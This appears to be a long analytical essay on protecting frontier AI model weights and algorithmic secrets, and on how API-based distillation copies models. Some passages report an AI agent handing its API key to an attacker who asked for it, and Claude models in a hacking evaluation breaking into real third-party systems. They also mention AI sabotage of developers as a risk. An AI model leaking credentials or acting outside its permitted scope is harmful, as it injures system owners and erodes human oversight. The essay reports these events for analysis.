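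RAND recommends only limited defenses against copying a model through its outputs. At SL3, it recommends limiting how many queries a customer can make with the same credentials, which does little against a customer with many accounts. SL4 adds measures that screen or modify outputs. RAND otherwise leaves misuse of legitimate APIs to other work, and it says the effectiveness of many AI-specific defenses is highly uncertain. A company could follow nearly all of RAND's recommendations and still have a customer train a decent imitation of its model.

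### The first SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top security level, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, set out to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, dated March 2026, is the first attempt to turn SL5 into specific requirements. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief contributed, though the task force says that contributing does not imply endorsement.

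Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and the ability to spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. To stop such an attacker, they propose putting the company's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept on this network in "weight enclaves", each housed in a single building and running only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Programmers couldn't write and run code there interactively. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave, and larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media.

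The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They have radio shielding and interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Even so, a disconnected network can unintentionally communicate with the internet. One expert told RAND that automated tests of classified networks find this happening about 300 times a year.

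A company that wants to sell access to a model can't achieve SL5 for it by following the draft standard, which allows nothing on the network that the public can reach. RAND had also said that serving customers at SL5 would need more research. The standard is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be more valuable for internal use than for sale. Keeping the model internal also prevents outsiders from distilling it, and the standard lists outputs and research software among the assets to protect.

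Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what any of this would cost (the $1 billion is the attacker's budget). The time required is clearer. Secure buildings take years to plan and build, and chipmakers have to design the security features into a chip before they finalize it, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late. The task force wants companies to do the slow work in advance so that they can switch on full protection within six months of deciding to.

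Research would also suffer. Training one model across several sites means exchanging huge amounts of data, and the authors admit that this may be infeasible if the data has to go by courier. They also doubt that private background checks can catch a state's agents without government help. No one has a reliable way to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on the models. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, so the authors ask whether this would provide meaningful assurance.

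RAND extended its framework to know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five security levels for algorithmic secrets, parallel to those for weights and meant to be used in addition to suitable protection for the weights. An egress limit is nearly useless against ideas an engineer can remember, so the main defense is compartmentalization, which limits how many people and machines hold all the information.

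The first two levels add little burden, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many frontier developers may already meet them. The third adds formal classification of information and programs against insider threats. At the top two levels, a company might have to build isolated facilities, vet staff to government standards, and restrict researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with daily work more than weight security does.

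### Known losses

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers. By early March someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model of unknown origin appeared on the hosting site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a quantized copy of one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. RAND cites these events as "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

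In both cases, the developer had shared the weights with outsiders and someone on the receiving end passed them on, so an egress limit at Meta or Mistral would not have helped. Neither leak resembled the state operation that Ladish and Heim feared.

OpenAI suffered an actual intrusion in early 2023. According to The New York Times, which revealed it in July 2024, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging and took details about its technology from an employee forum, without reaching the systems that housed its models. OpenAI's leaders told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. So the known loss was of algorithmic secrets rather than weights. (Employees have also taken trade secrets from AI companies.)

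American politicians have since begun to ask for more information. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the letter (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), they compare stealing weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint, and ask how the companies vet staff and detect insider threats. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), the senators worried that employees with ties to China could get access to advanced systems. Around October 1, Reuters reported on letters from Congressman Ro Khanna to AI firms and noted that few cases of stolen weights are known.

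### Why silence is weak evidence

How reassuring the short list is depends on how often a theft would become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that thieves have taken a frontier model's weights. Hearing of no such theft should lower that estimate only to about 44 percent if one theft in five becomes public, but to about 9 percent if nine in ten do.

The share of weight thefts that become public is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. RAND reports that most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies can also keep quiet about what they find, as OpenAI did for more than a year. The public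 learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because someone posted the files publicly, which a spy would have no reason to do.

A theft of model weights could be discovered, because large companies have many employees who might talk and because people might recognize a stolen model if the thief sold access to it. But a state that used the model only for its own research might never reveal the theft, and the early warnings were mostly about that case. None of this is evidence that such a theft has happened.

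A company can test how well its monitoring detects attempts to steal its weights. RAND's SL4 includes regular attempts by the company's own testers to remove the weights. If the monitors catch nine out of ten of these attempts, the absence of other alarms is some evidence that no one has stolen the weights, at least by methods the testers know how to imitate.

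## How security at the leading developers compared with what was asked

By the end of 2025 most large AI developers had promised in writing to protect their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. The policies of eleven, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, cover the security of weights. A typical policy names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and describes the safeguards the company would add once a model had them.

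Comparing these promises is much easier than finding out whether companies keep them, because the policies are public but the access logs and test results mostly are not. Outsiders learn about actual practice largely from the companies' own accounts, security incidents, and estimates by people who have worked with the companies.

### Thieves without a state behind them

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, aimed to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely once a model was dangerous enough. The five companies have since made quite different commitments. The table uses the 2025 versions of four policies and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's.

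| Company | Stated protection for weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least the existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI | A list of "High" security controls, with no statement of which attackers they should stop |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability, as recommendations |
| Meta | Few people with access, and protection against hacking; for the most dangerous models, as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable |
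| xAI | Security sufficient to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor |

xAI's promise is the easiest to test, since an auditor could hire skilled hackers and see how far they got. Meta's is the hardest, because the company can call any expensive measure commercially impracticable.

Anthropic has published the most detail about its security. In a list first posted in October 2024, which it described as non-binding, Anthropic (2026) said that employees would have no lasting high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. Staff computers would run only approved software. The company would plant fake weights to expose intruders, search its offices for listening devices, and hire outsiders to imitate corrupt employees and compromised suppliers. Most of this resembles RAND's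 SL3. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including a preliminary limit on outbound data.

Nobody outside the companies has published a test of whether those controls would stop a capable criminal group. Two people who know the companies have given estimates. In February 2024 Ladish, who had left Anthropic's security team in 2022, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that his "informed guess" put most developers between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart (2025), in the May talk *Security*, estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much lower. She based this on her work with the companies as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, and noted that none of it was publicly stated.

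Neither estimate comes from an audit, and both are old given how quickly security teams have grown. Anthropic's went from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by the time of Ladish's talk. But Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. If she was right, some developers in mid-2025 had not fully met even SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

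Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that in early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Claude Mythos, its newest model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic was using AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) on a scale that ordinary monitoring was not suited to. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and stopped most work on new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual jobs.

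As part of this effort, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. People had asked for measures of this sort, and making the changes delayed Anthropic's products. But the changes came in 2026, so for most of the first year of ASL-3, at least some accounts had standing access they didn't need and some clusters allowed outbound traffic by default. Anthropic apparently still had a good deal to do under ASL-3, even to protect against the attackers the standard was meant to stop.

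### States

Promises to protect model weights from states have weakened as models have become more capable. Anthropic's 2023 policy required enough security that a state could steal an ASL-3 model only at significant expense. The ASL-3 standard it activated in 2025 did not cover states that specifically targeted the company. At the time, Anthropic planned to protect weights from state-level attackers under a later standard, ASL-4, but had not yet set out the details.

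Anthropic never defined ASL-4. Instead, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, it again recommends SL4 for the industry, while its own plans are research projects on security, better monitoring and published reports.

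By its own reckoning, Anthropic commits to security about one RAND level below what would be adequate. Companies rarely publish this. Google DeepMind also recommends SL4 for AI that could take over AI research, but it addresses the recommendation to the industry and says its own adoption may depend on what others do. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it would define security for the highest level of capability later. The published plans for very powerful AI amount to SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale, and none of the five companies has promised SL5. This assessment is based on documents, and a company's actual security could be better or worse than its plan.

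Anthropic's attempts to go further show why SL5 is difficult. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic (2026) keeps updating, includes "moonshot" projects on extreme security, such as building a mock-up of a research environment that operates under it. In May 2026 the company moved that deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that the people on the project could work on ordinary hardening. It added that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

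By October, Anthropic had built the prototype and run workloads in it to measure how much productivity would suffer. It had not concentrated on matching physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". For the general hardening, it aims to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. But it says in the same roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the weights most worth stealing could exist months before the hardening is done.

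### Employees

Anthropic narrowed its promises most clearly on security against its own employees. Until May 2025, its ASL-3 security standard covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. On May 14, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It activated ASL-3 later that month.

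Anthropic counted employees as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, regardless of their skill. The exclusion therefore covered the employees best placed to steal the weights. It may also have covered some outsiders, because an outsider who takes over the account of someone with access can do much of what that person can do.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The biological weapons risk it was concerned about required many people to have access to a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt anyone can use to defeat the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. In its view, the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. It thought the dangers from automated AI research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company, which does not require theft.

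The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards. Outsiders who had received LLaMA posted its weights in 2023. Even if few employees would want to do this, one can be enough, which is why the 2023 White House commitments, which Anthropic had signed, asked for a program against insider threats.

Anthropic now recommends that developers of AI that can automate research be able to stop even malicious employees with the most access, up to the chief executive. Its own nearer goal is to have central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027, with AI models searching them for suspicious behavior, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It has also begun to share less with its own staff. Since July 2026, it has had to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously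 all staff with ordinary clearance would have seen them.

The other companies have disclosed less about insiders. OpenAI's controls include access management, and Meta's framework limits who may access a dangerous model, but neither company has published a definition of the insiders it expects to stop.

### Outside tests, and the testers

Karnofsky wanted reputable outsiders to try to break in before a company deployed a dangerous model. Anthropic's list of controls includes such testing, and OpenAI's framework calls for independent security audits with public summaries. Neither commitment requires the company to publish what the testers were able to access.

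Anthropic also provides for outside review of its risk reports, but requires it only when a report both covers a model that passes the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A trust that oversees the company can also request a review. Each year a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether the security works.

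Outside organizations grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, asks a panel of experts to judge evidence in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well a company's published policy covers identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Later that year it scored twelve policies on 65 criteria, and none got more than 35 percent.

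These grades are weak evidence of whether someone could steal the weights. They cover many subjects besides security, and the graders relied on documents and companies' answers to questions; none tried to break in. A developer would therefore do badly if it refused to describe its excellent defenses, and might do well with a good policy that nobody followed.

Testing by outsiders adds a security risk, because the testers need access. METR often gets models before their release, and sometimes sees reasoning traces that customers cannot. *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes METR's precautions. Staff had to log in with strong authentication and, for most services, from approved devices. METR's computers ran only approved software.

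An attacker still obtained an API key from METR the next month. METR (2026) later explained that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, outside most of those controls. The researcher had used AI to write an application that should have required a Google login, but a fault silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 of usage on public models. METR didn't notice at first because it was used to large bills and odd errors from its evaluations and wasn't paying for this usage.

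In May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. In the same period METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying a database of its test results. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but some sensitive output had got in. METR took the tool down early in the attack and put it back a few days later, not learning of the bug until an independent researcher reported it.

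The attackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything confidential. METR calls both incidents near-misses, and neither put weights at risk. But its most sensitive categories of information include hidden reasoning traces and details of architectures and training, which are useful for the other routes by which capabilities spread. A developer can follow all of RAND's recommendations for its weights and still have such material at a small non-profit, where one researcher's side project can expose it despite careful rules. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

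Anthropic had trouble with outside testing too. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models, running without some safeguards so that their hacking ability could be tested, had broken into real computer systems through a misconfigured environment at a third party. The Office of Rep. Casar points out in a letter that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident was in April and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute, which seems right, since the models were in someone else's environment that had been left connected to the internet. But it admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defense where it needed several. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3. Anthropic has asked testers to keep API keys outside the test environment and to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.

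### Security as a condition for the next model

The strongest demand was that a company should stop if its security was not good enough. Anthropic accepted this in a 2023 policy, and the policy's second version described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now commits to delay in two cases. In the first, it has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and it would delay until its own were as good. In other cases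 it can pause but has not promised to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some commitments don't depend on competitors, including ASL-3 protections for models that pass the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, so its evidence had persuaded few others to act. The American government had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety rules. And one company might be unable to reach the higher security levels alone; Anthropic cited RAND's finding that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It said it could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

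I think the last point deserves some credit, because a company that admits it can't meet a standard leaves outsiders better informed than one that quietly lowers the standard.

 But the effect is still that the pledge lapses when rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

This has some logic, because securing the weights does little to extend a lead over a rival that is about to catch up anyway. But securing them would still keep them from groups that could never train such a model.

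Anthropic's competitors had already allowed themselves similar exceptions. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says publicly that it has done so and stays more protective than that developer. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI's policy had conditions only for halting deployment.

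OpenAI's framework also covers models that the company has no plans to release. A model at "Critical", the highest level, needs safeguards while it is still in development. If OpenAI delayed its own work for this reason, outsiders would probably have to rely on the company's account of what the safeguards were and which work had stopped. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built better monitoring. It did this because of the incidents in outside tests, not because a model had crossed a threshold.

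### Who pays for security, and who benefits

Much of the burden of strong security is lost time. Researchers wait for approval to run experiments, can discuss their work with fewer colleagues, and can't freely take data out of the secure systems. This also hinders safety researchers, many of whom need close access to the newest model. Thiergart thought that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government security clearances were too slow for them. Many of their technical staff are not American citizens, and few would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data center.

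In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but acknowledged that he had little basis for the figure. He thought companies' own interests might lead them to reach SL3, and some of them to reach SL4, but not SL5.

The reason is that a company bears the whole cost of its security but only part of the harm from a theft. If a measure costs *C* and lowers the probability of theft by *p*, it pays for the company when

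*p* × (the company's own loss) > *C*,

whereas it is worthwhile for society when

*p* × (the company's own loss + everyone else's loss) > *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure costs a company $50 million and makes theft ten percentage points less likely. A theft would cost the company $300 million and other people $2 billion. The measure saves the company an expected $30 million, which is less than it costs, although the total expected benefit is $230 million.

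Competition makes this worse, since a careful company falls behind careless ones. Companies might all accept the cost if they could be sure their rivals were doing the same, but security is hard to demonstrate without helping attackers, so each company can reasonably suspect that its rivals are spending less. Thiergart suggested that governments could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reached a given level of security. Ladish preferred a partnership between government and industry, but warned that government involvement has its own risks.

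Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers shows that a company will commit substantial resources to security once it believes its model is a target. But it has no commercial reason to spend money on reducing the part of the risk that falls on other people.

### What companies must publish and report

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must disclose where it has removed material. In its February 2026 report, the section on known chemical and biological weapons has less than a page on the security of model weights. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account would help thieves, but less than a page is too little for a reader to check anything.

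Self-reporting can still reveal failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's notes on the company's second risk report, mentions that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. The gap concerned misuse rather than theft, and the public knows about it only because the company chose to investigate and disclose what it found.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this into law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A company can face a penalty for breaking its published promises, so it has reason to keep them but also to promise little.

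Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California, but theft of weights, or unauthorized access to them, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. They would not have to report that a spy agency had copied a model and quietly used it for research. New York's legislature passed a broader rule in its RAISE Act, which made theft of weights reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers then rewrote the act to follow California's rule more closely. The rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

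The European Union asks for more in its AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025. Signatories must specify which kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and must report serious breaches, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

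The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. This follows RAND's point that there is no value in guarding what is already public, and it weakens the legal case for protecting a given set of weights as open-weight models improve. California's clause covers the modification and transfer of weights. A customer who trains a student model on another model's answers does neither, so a developer could fully comply with the clause while customers copied its model's abilities through the API.

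## How training on another model's outputs works, and what it fails to copy

Suppose a company's chatbot is decent in general but weak at programming, and the company wants to improve it by distilling a competitor's model that programs well. How much the chatbot improves depends on what the company asks the competitor's model, how much of that model's work the API shows, and how good the chatbot already is.

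### From prompts to a trained student

The company first chooses prompts. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a developer can target specific skills through which prompts it sends and how many. For programming, the prompts might be bug reports, half-finished functions and descriptions of small applications. The company sends them to the teacher model and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the API shows and any commands the teacher issues to other software.

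Many of these answers are not worth learning from because they are wrong, repetitive or refusals. A program can filter out bad code by running tests on it, and can compare a mathematical result with a known solution. But if the company simply discards the teacher's failures, it may be left with mostly easy problems.

*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compared several ways of handling those failures: keeping every reasoning trace, keeping only the traces that reached the right answer, or giving the model the right answer and asking it to explain that answer or correct its own attempt. Averaged over three models, adding repaired traces helped, but performance fell when the model had consistently seen the answer in advance. This may be because an explanation of a known answer leaves out the search that the student needs to learn.

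The next step is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and the result depends on how the training examples are built. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), which trained small models to summarize court opinions, reports that a student trained only on the teacher's reasoning often responded to a request for a summary with more reasoning and no summary. Keeping the ordinary request in the training examples, while still training only on the reasoning, avoided this problem.

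Many developers then use reinforcement learning. This stage doesn't need a teacher model if a program can check whether an answer is good. No program can do that reliably for essays or advice, but a strong model can grade them instead.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, describes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) how using a teacher model as a grader can transfer more than grades. A customer asks the teacher to explain its whole method of assessment, including what counts as quality, how it finds errors and how it weighs competing considerations. That explanation is itself a reasoning trace that the customer can train on. The teacher can also write new practice problems for the student. A company could therefore benefit a good deal from a competitor's model without training on any of that model's ordinary answers.

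These steps are all common. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia distilled its recent Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the American research institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models. The technique is the same whether or not the teacher's owner permits it.

### What a probability contains that an answer doesn't

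Distillation is older than chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave the classic account in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which deals with networks that choose among a fixed set of options. Such a network gives each option a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The number *T*, called the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities out more evenly.

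For example, a network shown a photograph of a dog might give "dog" a score of 2, "wolf" a score of 1 and "car" a score of 0.

| Option | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Wolf | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Car | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A person would label a photograph of a dog just "dog", but a network's probabilities also show that the animal looks more like a wolf than a car. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that if several options get high probabilities, the image may lie close to the boundary between them, which a bare label can't convey. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one option, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature to increase the smaller probabilities.

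They trained the student to match these softened probabilities. If the teacher's probabilities are *pᵢ* and the student's are *qᵢ*, both at the same high temperature, training reduces

loss = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*,

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often add a second term that rewards the student for giving the correct label. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

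A language model makes a similar choice for every token (a word or piece of a word), with tens of thousands of options each time. A developer that distills its own model, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes as routine, can use all of those probabilities. If an API returns only text, the customer sees just the one token that the teacher picked at each step. The customer can then train the student to make the sampled answers as likely as possible, by maximizing

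Σₜ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt and *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer.

Over enough samples, this pushes the student toward the same probabilities as direct matching at a temperature of 1, but it takes far more data. In the dog example, a customer who saw only the chosen option would need dozens of samples to learn that the probabilities were roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a long text, the teacher rarely reaches the same position twice, so the customer usually gets one sample per position.

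A developer who can get only text from the teacher also can't use some efficient methods. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes one in which the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates every token. To do this exactly, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher didn't write, and an ordinary text API doesn't provide them.

A customer can make up for missing probabilities by collecting more answers, but not for a reasoning trace that the API never returns. More answers also don't give the customer the teacher's weights, which are the target of model extraction.

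### The students of 2023 copied style

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a student model based on the smallest LLaMA model, which had 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model, at a total cost of less than $600. Alpaca followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did, and it prompted many imitations. It seemed possible that anyone could have a chatbot close to the best for a few hundred dollars.

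*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training a student model on a proprietary model's outputs improved its style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Raters recruited online had trouble telling the imitations from the proprietary models, even though the two clearly differed in ability. A student model can easily copy confident, well-organized prose, and raters in a hurry may not check whether what it says is true.

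This makes sense given the training data. Every answer gives a student another example of a chatbot's tone, but a particular fact may appear only once or never. The students therefore had to rely on what LLaMA had learned in pre-training, and LLaMA was well behind ChatGPT.

*The False Promise* concluded that a company could protect its advantage by pre-training a powerful base model. But it also concluded that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behavior of the other's chatbot without paying people to write training examples. The 2023 results therefore showed that a weak student gains little from imitation, but they provided much less evidence about what a strong student could gain.

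### Reasoning traces changed the results

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, along with six smaller student models. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and used no reinforcement learning on them. The student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The same base model solved 47.0 percent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher. Because DeepSeek owned R1, the teacher, it had complete reasoning traces to train on.

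Later that month, Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1* that a small number of traces could be enough. They chose 1,000 questions, collected reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the same competition rose from about 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when the researchers also forced it to reason for longer.

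A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. They probably trained the student to use the mathematics it had already learned, by working for longer and checking its steps. If so, much of the result is due to Alibaba's pre-training. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

Training the same student with and without traces tests more directly what they add. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports this comparison for three small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and MATH, a harder set. The table shows the percentage of problems each student solved.

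| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

The gap is very large on the easier problems, but it probably exaggerates the value of hidden reasoning. Small models need to work through a problem, and training them to give the final answer immediately teaches them to skip that step. Customers of a commercial API usually get a good explanation with the answer, even if they can't see the trace. The benefit of full traces also depends heavily on the student model. In the table, they added 34 points on MATH for the Qwen model and fewer than two for the smallest Llama.

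*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found a much smaller gap for models that carry out tasks on websites. A student trained on complete records of the teacher's work, including its reasoning, succeeded at 41.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 33.6 percent for a student trained without the reasoning. The second student could still learn a lot because the teacher's clicks and typing are a step-by-step record of how to do the task.

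Cutting the reasoning short did more harm than removing it. The blocks of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters. Cutting each block to 500 characters lowered the success rate to 31.0 percent, and cutting it to 250 lowered the rate to 26.8 percent. The experimenters suspect that the student model learned to stop reasoning partway through.

They also found that giving the teacher a larger thinking budget produced a worse student, with a success rate of 24.4 percent. They attribute this to the teacher doing more of its thinking internally and putting less of it into the visible text. A better teacher may therefore produce worse training data if its extra thinking is hidden.

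### A trace the student can follow

Even when the customer can see all the reasoning, the longest trace isn't necessarily the best one for training a student model. *Recursive Offline Distillation* found that students did slightly better with short to medium traces and notably worse with longer ones. A small model may be unable to reproduce an argument that a large model can produce easily.

Researchers have responded by adapting the traces to the student. The method in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) edits the student's own drafts using the evidence supplied with the question. A fixed copy of a model matched to the student then helps choose between the original and edited versions, so the student learns from text close to what it might have written itself.

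*TraceForge* (2026) replaces the teacher's reasoning with a new trace, written by a separate model in a style familiar to the student's model family. In the developers' tests, with questions and answers held fixed, these substitutes beat the teacher's own traces by 3.7 and 7.1 points. The model that wrote them was trained only on outputs from Qwen3.8-Max, an Alibaba model whose terms, the developers say, allow this. It was given no text from Claude or an OpenAI model.

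If other teams get similar results, a customer may be able to replace much of a hidden trace without extracting it. However, *Beyond the Answer* cites controlled work in which reasoning written to fit a known correct answer made student models worse. The *TraceForge* substitutes may work because they suit the student so well, or their advantage may be limited to the tasks the developers chose. Independent tests on other kinds of problems would help to settle this.

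### OpenAI's experiment with exact traces

The most relevant test for frontier developers is one that OpenAI ran on its own models and described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20, 2026. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same pre-trained model. One learned from what an ordinary user can see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

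OpenAI gave the students two cybersecurity tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The scores below, in percent, are for the largest inference budget OpenAI tried, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. They come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report that reproduces OpenAI's figures.

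| Test and stage | Student trained on visible content | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after fine-tuning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
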